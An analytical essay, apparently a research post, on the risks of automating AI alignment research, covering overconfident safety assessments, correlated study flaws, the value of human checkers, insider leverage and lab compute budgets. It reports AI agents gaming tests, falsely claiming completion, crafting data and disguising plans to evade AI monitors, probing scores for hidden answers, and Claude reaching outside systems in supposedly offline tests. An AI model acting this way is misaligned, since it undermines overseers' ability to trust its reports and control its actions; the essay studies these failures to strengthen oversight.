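In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue that letting AI do alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim. They set aside deliberate sabotage, though it is an obvious danger. They also set aside research that fails to find a solution, because the lab would know it had failed.

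They are worried about the safety assessment, an overall estimate, built from many studies, of how likely a model is to be dangerously misaligned. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before deploying a more capable model, a lab needs a safety assessment that shows low risk and is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities can be trusted.
2. Producing the assessment unavoidably involves fuzzy tasks.
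3. Human judgement on some of these tasks is systematically flawed, so the research will contain errors that reviewers don't notice.
4. Agents' errors will be harder to catch than people's.
5. The lab can't rely on trial and error to correct the assessment, because it may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

*Therefore*, a lab could deploy a badly misaligned AI in the sincere belief that it was safe.

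Premise 2 is the easiest to accept. A lab can't give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much these substitutes reveal about the real model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

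Chen and colleagues considered their August study comparatively safe to automate because they used a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to check whether a repair had worked. But people had already decided that the benchmark measured the right thing. Making that decision is a fuzzy task, and agents may not be ready to take it over. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

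### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Premise 3 depends on the word "systematically". If reviewers made unrelated mistakes, a lab could hire more of them and go with the majority. Adding reviewers doesn't help when they all tend to overlook the same thing.

Bowkis and colleagues support the premise with the history of science and evidence that current models misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise a false claim of success. Neither rate measures how often a reviewer would miss a false claim in alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate this.

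They give five reasons for premise 4, that people will find it harder to catch errors in agents' research than in human research.

*Optimisation pressure.* Developers train agents partly on human approval, which mostly removes the mistakes that people notice. If a paper has ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, a reviewer who catches only obvious errors finds half of them. If training removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, the paper has half as many errors as before, but the reviewer now catches only one in ten.

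Agents may make alien mistakes, which are errors that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals it contains a test for scheming, and the model being tested might read the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Models can also recognise an author's style from very subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check.

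*Correlated research.* Copies of one model share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to share blind spots.

Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully. Reviewers may feel pressure to hurry, and a shared assumption can more easily go unnoticed in a large body of studies.

A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human understands, in which case no human could find a mistake in it.

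Volume is already a problem, and optimisation pressure probably is too, but the last reason concerns AI much more capable than today's. Carlsmith's plan only needs agents about as good as the best human experts, and people have some experience judging research at that level. Alien mistakes could also make checking easier as well as harder, because a strange error is sometimes easier to spot than a familiar one.

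The problem gets worse once agents also design the measures. If an agent invents a measure with a hidden flaw, every later study that tries to improve scores on that measure inherits the flaw.

### Why trial and error may not fix them

Other sciences recover from poor judgement because later experiments expose the mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is worse off than either, because the experiment that would expose an overconfident safety assessment is deploying the model.

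The argument applies much more to the assessment than to the studies behind it. Labs can easily correct many individual findings, as Anthropic did when it tried one of the April methods on Sonnet 4. Carlsmith similarly argues that a company can retry a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude got into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and had disclosed three in July. But the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. They found a fourth case in that set.

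Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to review them all, so people could not have done this without AI. But the fourth case had been discovered because staff had to prepare evidence for an outside evaluator.

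### Ten studies with one shared flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound, because the person who combines the studies may misjudge how likely they are to fail together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the "persona selection model", the theory that an AI assistant's behaviour is that of a character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

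Suppose the new model is dangerous and each of ten studies has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all the studies share a flaw that makes them miss the danger. Each study still has a 10% chance of missing it overall, so when there is no shared flaw, each must miss it about 5.3% of the time. The chance that *n* studies all miss it is then

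P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ

| Number of studies | All miss the danger, if independent | All miss the danger, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

The second study helps a lot, but the other eight barely help. Even if agents produced a thousand more, the chance would stay at about 5%.

The lab wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous after the studies have found nothing. Suppose its estimate beforehand was 20%, and that the studies never raise false alarms. One clean study reduces the probability to about 2.4%. Ten clean studies with the possible shared flaw reduce it only to 1.2%. Wrongly treating the ten as independent would give a probability of about one in 40 billion.

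A good checker could do more here than another batch of studies. If a person had a 50% chance of spotting the shared flaw, so that the agents could redo the work without it, the chance of missing the danger would fall from 5% to about 2.5%. If a second set of studies were based on entirely different assumptions and had its own independent 5% chance of a shared flaw, the chance of both sets missing the danger would be about 0.25%. Checkers should therefore ask what assumptions all the studies share and what research would avoid them.

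Finding this out is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even if no two of them are. Suppose studies A and B each have an independent 50% chance of failing, and study C fails whenever A and B both fail or both succeed. Any two of the three look independent, so a reviewer who compared the papers in pairs would find nothing wrong, but all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers would simplify the comparison, but the reviewer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

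### Using agents to improve the checking

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks labs should first automate the research that people can check with experiments, then use large amounts of it to find better ways of checking the rest.

One method he would test is debate, in which one AI argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false answer, before a judge who doesn't know which is which. Agents could try many versions to find which ones most often lead the judge to the true answer. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance enable those people to catch the mistakes.

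Another experiment would keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. Success would be evidence that people can get reliable answers from an AI on a subject they can't judge well themselves. Carlsmith also expects companies to spend heavily on this problem, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to grade, such as designing products or looking for cures.

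Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same experiments but doubt that existing methods are enough. Many of those methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next frontier model. Current methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

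They see a similar problem with training agents on easier tasks. A lab might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict the results of bad tests.

All of Carlsmith's experiments need questions with known answers. The two sides disagree about whether methods that work on those questions will also work when nobody knows the answer. Carlsmith himself says that combining varied evidence into an accurate risk assessment is partly conceptual work, and he is only cautiously optimistic that a lab could build an expert-level research agent without major conceptual advances. He also warns that a scheming AI could spoil the plan by behaving well in the experiments or holding back its best research.

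### Cheating in the August study

Some errors are easier to find because they show up in the agents' records. After each run of the August study, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every case the monitor had flagged and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Human researchers do this too. In ten cases, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its run, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the cheating methods was among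 the reported results.

This is fairly reassuring about the study's main results, but the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found, so the true rate could be higher. The agents and the reviewer were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or report only their best runs. The agents' written reasoning helped because they often said in it what they were doing.

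The April agents were harder to keep from cheating. Some worked out hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues patched the test environment, but the agents found new workarounds. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers concluded that people should test agents' methods on completely new data, which works without anyone having to guess how an agent might cheat.

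### METR's review of a safety assessment

The cheating figures are for problems that can be scored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, is a better example of the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Its misalignment section argues for eight main claims, several of which depend on further claims.

One of the eight is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four arguments for this. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on each of the first two, which are its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the others, which are its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and the way it trained the current models.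 The combined conclusion is stronger than that of any single argument, which is reasonable only if the four are unlikely to fail together.

The evidence from earlier and current models might well be misleading for the same reason, because both could behave well only when they recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude could have the same blind spots as the models under review.

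The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of that part of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

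This check is useful because it gives the reviewers' reasons as well as their conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic, but the reasons show that the agreement may not last, because models are becoming more capable. METR had raised the same concern a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in Anthropic's evaluations.

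The difficulty remains even with better access. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw a lot of private evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The reviewers were experienced and could question the staff, so a slightly better checker probably couldn't remove this difficulty.

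### What a checker can do in a day

The day-to-day work is more manageable. Each August run produced about 150 methods in 48 hours. A person who read about all of them in one eight-hour day would have just over three minutes for each.

The agents' short papers allow a better check. Each paper had to give reasons for the method, training data and settings, and cite at least five earlier works. The system locked the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not change its reasons after seeing the score. The monitor that compared the code with the paper also rejected a method if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the experiment. An agent that edited its code had to get approval again.

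A checker could spend the day like this:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the papers for the five best methods closely | 2.5 hours |
| Skim 12 others chosen at random | 2 hours |
| Read 25 questions from one benchmark and 25 of the model's answers | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Look at the cases the AI monitor flagged, and plan a new test for the winner | 1 hour 50 minutes |

In the meantime, an agent could retrain the five best methods three times each with new random settings. At half an hour each, the 15 runs would take seven and a half hours on one GPU. This would expose lucky repeats, the only form of cheating that got near the top in August.

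The random sample would be a poor way to catch cheating. At the August rate, about four of the 150 methods would involve cheating, and a sample of 12 would include at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. Even if it did, the paper might look normal. AI monitors that read every record are better suited to catching it. The checker's time is better spent on questions the monitors don't cover, such as whether a model that scores well on a deception benchmark has become more honest or has only learned what the benchmark's questions look like.

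Even if the paper is honest, part of the winner's score may be due to luck, so the checker also needs the new test.

At one day per run, 10,000 agents working around the clock would need about a thousand checkers. A lab with fewer would have to leave most runs to AI monitors, and its checkers would have to decide which runs a person should check.

### Does weak checking make a good checker more valuable?

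Checking works differently for each of Carlsmith's kinds of research. When success is measured by a number, fresh data and AI monitors can catch many of the errors, and a person contributes mostly by questioning that metric.

A skilled checker probably matters most in ordinary science. If agents report that a new training method stops a model from deceiving people, a good checker might suspect that the model has learned to recognise the test, and ask the agents for an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. The checker doesn't have to be right, because the agents can test the idea within hours or days. Thinking of the rival explanation is the scarce skill, and agents make it more useful.

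Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that any checker could fully check an overall safety assessment. They suggest choosing and training reviewers carefully, and having groups of experts revise their judgements in structured rounds, but they expect this to fall short because human judgement is limited. If experts share a bias, hiring the best of them may not remove it. Experts believed in the luminiferous aether for decades, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley, followed by Einstein's theory, ended that belief.

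A checker who can't certify that a model is safe can still improve a decision. In the example with ten studies, a checker who noticed only that the studies might share a flaw would raise the estimated risk from one in 40 billion to about one in 80. Jurkovic and colleagues made a similar contribution when they accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said the evidence was inadequate. Premise 4 is therefore plausible if it means that people can catch some important errors and recognise when a conclusion is too confident, but much weaker if it means that they can guarantee a model is safe.

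Some of the best examples of such checking involved people outside the labs. The METR reviewers were outsiders, and Anthropic found its fourth security incident because it was preparing transcripts for METR. Working at a lab makes it easier to check research every day, before the lab builds on it, though an outsider may be better placed to question an assumption that everyone there shares.

Researchers could measure whether some people are much better at this than others. To learn which errors escape review, Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A lab could also use the exercise to compare candidates for a checking job, and someone considering this career could try it with public models and published papers before applying.

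## Estimating the difference one insider makes

A person can be excellent at choosing or checking research and still make little difference at a lab, because the lab might have hired someone else who would have made the same decisions. Premise 5 depends on how often this happens. An estimate needs an exact definition of leverage:

leverage = value of all research if the person takes the post − value of all research if they don't

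The second value includes the work of whoever would get the post instead, and the work the person would have done in another job. The unit below is the agent-hour, the value of one hour of an agent's work on whatever it would have studied without the person.

Seniority gives someone authority, and access gives them better models and information, but neither is leverage by itself. The number of agents someone directs is also a poor measure of leverage. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams doing the same work are hardly more useful than one. A director may learn less from a hundred agents that repeat one another's experiments than from ten that don't.

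### The estimate as a product

Within the post itself, four factors determine a person's leverage:

leverage = H × s × g × d

H is the number of agent-hours the person directs, and s is the share of those hours they redirect to different work. The gain, g, is how much more valuable the new work is. The last factor, d, is the chance that a replacement would not have made the same choice.

Take the 600,000 agent-hours that 100 agents would work in a year, as costed earlier for an outside group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the person redirects 10% of them to work worth 20% more, and that a replacement would have chosen alike in three cases out of four:

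600,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 3,000 agent-hours

The insider adds half a percent to the value of the research. The lab could buy 3,000 more agent-hours for $66,000 at the April price of $22 an hour. A researcher would earn $300,000 for 2,000 hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

The lab makes a different comparison, between filling the post and leaving it empty. Leaving it empty would lose the lab the full 12,000 agent-hours, worth $264,000. A post can therefore be four times as valuable to the lab as any one applicant.

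### Which factor matters most

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so a factor matters more the further it could be from its value in the example. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | In the example | Low value | Leverage | High value | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours directed | 600,000 | 60,000 | 300 | 6 million | 30,000 |
| Share redirected | 10% | 1% | 300 | 50% | 15,000 |
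| Gain from redirecting | 20% | −50% | −7,500 | 200% | 30,000 |
| Chance a replacement would differ | 25% | 5% | 600 | 100% | 12,000 |

The gain matters most because it has no upper limit and is the only factor that can be negative. Nobody can look it up. The agent-hours could vary just as widely, but an applicant can ask about the budget before taking the job.

Multiplying averages can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half of the redirected hours come from obvious choices, which gain 40% and which any replacement would also have made. The other half come from contested choices, which gain nothing on average and which a replacement would have made differently half the time. The average gain is still 20% and the average chance of differing is still 25%, so the formula gives 3,000, but the true leverage is zero. If the contested choices gained 40% and the obvious ones gained nothing,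 the true leverage would be 6,000.

The gain from one insider could plausibly be zero, since nobody has shown that any of the TASTE researchers were right where they disagreed. An applicant should therefore estimate the gain only for decisions on which a likely replacement would disagree.

### Evidence on the gain

The 2.3-fold advantage that Sherburn measured for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a rough estimate for one kind of decision, the design of experiments. On problems with a clear score, a person who insisted on designing the experiments would reduce the value of each hour of compute by about 57%.

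When Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, the model's compute efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Taken literally, this means an expert could get 85% more out of the same compute. That overstates the experts' advantage, because they had seen the score, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance. Still, the result suggests that a director should mostly leave agents alone on problems that are easy to score and intervene on hard-to-score problems.

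In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents generate 219,655 ideas in several scientific fields, using five agent frameworks and five language models. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from. A director might therefore also make a difference by moving some agents to neglected questions. But an idea may be unusual because it's bad, and the August study got more novel methods from a simple rule, without a director.

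### Who would have had the job instead

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) uses the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's impact is smaller than 100 lives, because another surgeon would probably have saved some of those patients. The article's main point is that nobody knows how much smaller it is, because an employer may be unable to fill the post at the same salary, or the runner-up may be much worse.

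A job offer is some evidence of how much difference an applicant would make. 80,000 Hours argues in its guide to lab jobs that someone who gets an offer should expect to do the work better than the next candidate, and therefore to do more harm if the work is harmful. It also considers replaceability usually too hard to model. That caution fairly applies to the 25% in the example, though an applicant can at least ask the employer what it would do if they declined.

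The runner-up for the lab job also goes on to work elsewhere. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* traces the resulting chain, in which the runner-up displaces another candidate at a second organisation, that candidate moves to a third, and each organisation may end up with someone slightly better. This matters for safety teams, where many applicants want the same thing. Suppose a person adds 3,000 agent-hours in the lab job, and the runner-up adds 1,000 elsewhere compared with the candidate they displace. If the person would have added 2,500 at a non-profit, taking the lab job adds only 1,500 overall (3,000 + 1,000 − 2,500).

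### When the result is negative

A confident person with poor judgement does more damage than a hesitant one, because they redirect more agents. If they move half of the agents to work worth 20% less, their leverage is −15,000 agent-hours.

Losses from wrong decisions can cancel much of the gain from right ones. Someone who gains 20% when right and loses 20% when wrong, and who is right 60% of the time, gains only 4% on average. In the original example, that would reduce the leverage from 3,000 to 600.

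Even a good director can have negative leverage. The formula assumes that a replacement who chose differently would have left the agents on their existing work. If the replacement would instead have found work worth 30% more, a director whose choice gained 20% leaves the lab 1,500 agent-hours worse off.

Approving a false result can be worse. Suppose agents waste 60,000 hours building on it. If a replacement would have caught the error one time in four, the expected loss is 15,000 agent-hours, five times the gain in the original example. The formula also leaves out the misleading safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which may do more harm than the wasted work.

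### Four hard cases

Agent-hours, rank and leverage come apart in these cases, which all use the same 600,000 agent-hours.

| Person | Share affected | Gain | Chance a replacement would differ | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher with a large budget and a fixed problem | 5% | 5% | 25% | 375 |
| Senior researcher who sets the measure for every agent | 100% | 20% | 25% | 30,000 |
| Checker who can only say no, and stops one false result | 10% | 100% | 25% | 15,000 |
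| Tenth member of a team whose other nine agree | 0% | 20% | 25% | 0 |

The junior researcher runs as many agents as anyone else in the table. But someone else has chosen the problem and the measure, and agents already make most of the remaining choices well.

The senior researcher's choice of measure affects every hour of the automated research. A poor measure would do as much harm as a good one would do good, and picking the standard benchmark that anyone would have picked makes no difference.

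The checker's figure assumes that the agents have ordinary work to go back to and that the lab follows the checker's decision. It also leaves out mistaken refusals. Suppose the checker refuses a good result that would have made the next 60,000 agent-hours of work worth 20% more, and a replacement would have had a 75% chance of approving it. The refusal loses the equivalent of 9,000 agent-hours on average, more than half of what the checker gained by stopping the false result.

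If the team decides by majority and the other nine researchers already agree, the tenth can't change the outcome by voting. Trammell makes a similar point about identical AI researchers, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The tenth researcher could still persuade the others, or the team could give each member a tenth of the agents. If the tenth researcher redirected all 60,000 hours of work by their share of the agents with a 20% gain, and any likely replacement would have sided with the nine, the leverage would be 12,000.

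### Why extra directors add less

The first director can fix the most obvious mistakes, which leaves fewer for the second. Suppose mistakes in a lab's research plans would waste 24,000 agent-hours, and each director independently notices half of them. The first director saves 12,000 agent-hours, the second 6,000, the third 3,000 and the tenth about 23. If the directors all notice the same mistakes, only the first saves any time.

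Directors also have to coordinate. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how long a project takes when n people each work with AI agents:

time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

E is the number of decisions in the project and c is the human effort each one takes. β is the cost of keeping people's aims consistent, τ is how much each person produces with agents, and γ is the cost of combining that output. More people shorten the first term and lengthen the second, so the fastest team has

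n = √(cE / (β + γτ))

Liang considers a project of 5,000 decisions. Without AI, Liang sets c at 1, β at 0.5 and γ at 0, and the best team has 100 people. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, c falls to 0.1 and γ rises to 0.1, and the best team has 18 people. Each person then covers about 270 decisions instead of 50, so leverage per person can rise even when the project needs fewer people.

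Liang chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. Most of the fall comes from the lower effort per decision, since the best team would have 32 people even if combining the output took no effort. The example also assumes that the project's size is fixed. A lab with cheap agents would probably attempt more research, but the best team size grows only with the square root of the work. The project would have to be 30 times as large for the best team to have 100 people again.

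*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that companies may employ fewer researchers as agents take over their work, leaving less human labour for oversight, and that the remaining staff may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Smaller teams also make each successful applicant easier to replace, because when a lab fills 18 posts instead of 100 from the same pool, the best person it turns away is stronger.

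### Published models of the human bottleneck

Several models estimate how much people limit automated research. Most start from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if AI does a fraction f of the work instantly, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − f) times faster. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applied this law to the question of whether an automated researcher could do 1,000 years of work in a week. That would require about a 52,000-fold speedup, so people could do no more than one week's worth of the 1,000 years of work.

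| Model | What limits research | When people stop mattering |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tasks AI can't yet do | Never entirely |
| Tadepalli | Tasks AI can't yet do, though other work can partly make up for them | They become ordinary extra labour once AI can do nearly everything |
| AI Futures | First coding, then research judgement | When AI matches the top human researcher |
| Liang | Decisions whose answers agents can't predict | When agents can handle the whole task, including the checking |

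METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that people work only on what AI can't do. At 90% automation, each remaining task therefore gets ten times as much human attention. But the model has steep diminishing returns to labour, so doubling the human staff would increase research output by only about 7% to 27% under the ranges METR considers plausible, which it calls educated guesses.

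*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. METR's model is the special case in which it can't. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited compute, METR's assumption limits research output to ten times what people alone would produce, while Tadepalli's limits it to about 370 times.

The same model shows how the value of one more person could rise and then fall sharply as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. With ten people and AI labour equal to 1,000 researchers, an eleventh person adds one researcher's worth of work if no tasks are automated, about 5 if AI can do half of them, and 22 if it can do 90%. The gain falls back to about 5 at 97%. Past 99% it is 1, because AI can then do almost all the work and an extra person works alongside it.

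*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats research judgement as a separate skill, and in its model all human researchers become obsolete once AI matches the best of them at it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also says that a lack of research taste could keep progress dependent on human labour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) instead identifies the limit as people's capacity to verify what AI produces. On that view, people who check AI's work would keep their leverage longer than people who choose the research questions.

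These models mostly describe AI research or the economy in general, so they are only a rough guide to alignment. They are also of little use for estimating replaceability. Tadepalli criticises older models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But the new model also treats all human researchers as identical, so it can estimate what one more researcher adds but not whether it matters which candidate the lab hires.

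## Who decides what safety research is done inside a lab

The leverage formula starts with the agent-hours a person directs, so it assumes that the lab lets them direct any. The first half of premise 5 is that an insider will have real influence. That could mean running agents on their own questions, getting more of the company's compute for safety, or producing a result that makes the company delay a model.

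Researchers need less permission to run agents than to retrain a frontier model or hold back a product. OpenAI's researchers already use agents so heavily that no manager could approve every question the agents work on. But retraining a frontier model takes part of a budget that other teams also want, and holding back a product requires persuading executives who will lose money by agreeing. An employee could therefore run hundreds of agents and still have no influence over how the budget is spent or whether a product is released.

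### The compute OpenAI promised its safety team

The best-documented fight over a safety budget is one Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever lost at OpenAI. In July 2023, OpenAI promised their superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, "over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team said it never got close to that amount.

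Nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. One source said it could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also tied the promise to the compute it had in 2023, which was sure to grow. If it doubled every year, setting aside a fifth of the 2023 amount each year for four years would take about 5% of the compute OpenAI used over that period, and setting aside a twentieth would take about 1.3%.

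In practice the team got an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between reviews, but Kahn's sources said that executives routinely refused. The team published a paper on training a strong model with a weak teacher, the problem that Anthropic's agents took up in April 2026, but the shortage of GPUs held back its more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. One source disagreed and said the problem had been there from the start.

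Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind", and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. The company did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theorizing about how to make future ones safe.

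This is evidence against premise 5. Leike led alignment at the company, had a famous co-leader and could point to a public promise, but he still couldn't get the GPUs. A newcomer would have none of those advantages. However, this evidence comes from one company more than two years ago, and the promise was too vague for anyone to easily prove that OpenAI had broken it.

Having a senior leader doesn't protect other kinds of research either. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (February 2026) cited ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. A vice-president of research was among those who left over the change.

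### Where the compute went when OpenAI restricted Astra

A safety finding can take compute away from one model without giving any of it to safety research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed GPUs went to other models. OpenAI reported that this raised the other models' allocation by 17%. Together with the 59% fall for Astra, this implies that Astra's share of the training workloads in question dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, while total use fell by around 2%.

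OpenAI concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when someone introduces a new control. Researchers had other experiments ready to run. Hobbhahn's advice to write proposals for future agents could help here, because a safety team with a finished proposal would have a better chance of claiming GPUs that suddenly become free.

Safety researchers did benefit from the restrictions. OpenAI had to move its experiments into more secure computing environments before restarting them, and it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that safety and alignment work would move first.

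OpenAI also expanded the AI monitors that watch its models during training and testing, and it estimates that they use about 20% as much compute as the model activity they watch. So the company is now willing to devote a lot of compute to making its current models safer, whereas the superalignment team wanted compute to study models that didn't exist yet. The change fits what Altman and Brockman said in 2024, and it suggests that an insider will find it much easier to get a budget for work on current models' safety than for a long-term research programme.

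### Ten people in an indifferent company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a worse situation in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). A company is in a great hurry, and its leaders talk about the risks of AI in general. Ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own models are misaligned, but the leaders don't.

In Shlegeris's scenario, the ten safety staff have some freedom because the company, like many start-ups, lets people work without asking permission. They have little political capital and can only make themselves easier to tolerate than to fire. The company will drop any of their measures that gets in the way of another team's work. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's compute.

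Commenters disagreed about the 3% of compute. The one who had talked Shlegeris into that figure started from headcount, by which ten people out of a thousand researchers would get 1%. He thought they could get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would be easy to justify for other reasons. A commenter with experience at Google also started from 1% but lowered it to 0.3%, since safety teams usually run smaller experiments and the company would value their work less. Another thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the superalignment team. Assuming compute doubles every year, this is true if the promise meant 1.3% but not if it meant 5%.

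At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, even 0.3% would come to about $30 million. At the April price of $22 an hour, that would keep roughly 600 agents working around the clock for the whole quarter, or 60 for each of the ten people. A group that nobody listens to could therefore direct a great deal of automated research, but it would have a much harder time getting the company to use the results.

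The commenter from Google thought that doing almost anything useful makes someone else's work harder. Even a small safety measure means pestering busy people for information, and large companies share information badly. He made a partial exception for monitors that check the models' activity afterward.

Other commenters worried that the ten could lose their access altogether. The company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. Or it might automate so much that a small trusted group could build the most powerful AI in secret, leaving everyone else out.

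Shlegeris still thinks ten such people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful. He also expects outsiders to help by doing research that the ten can use with little effort. Some of the ten would have to be unusually good at office politics, as the commenter who defended the 3% figure admitted.

An extra safety researcher may make less difference at a lab that already has many. One commenter, who often talks to people thinking of leaving AI labs, usually advises them to stay if their company has very few safety staff. He did not apply this advice to Anthropic, where many people would already try to introduce sensible safety measures.

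### Findings that stopped a model

OpenAI slowed or stopped its models at least four times in ten weeks during the summer and autumn of 2026. The table draws on the company's accounts and news reports: Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

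| Date | What OpenAI had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
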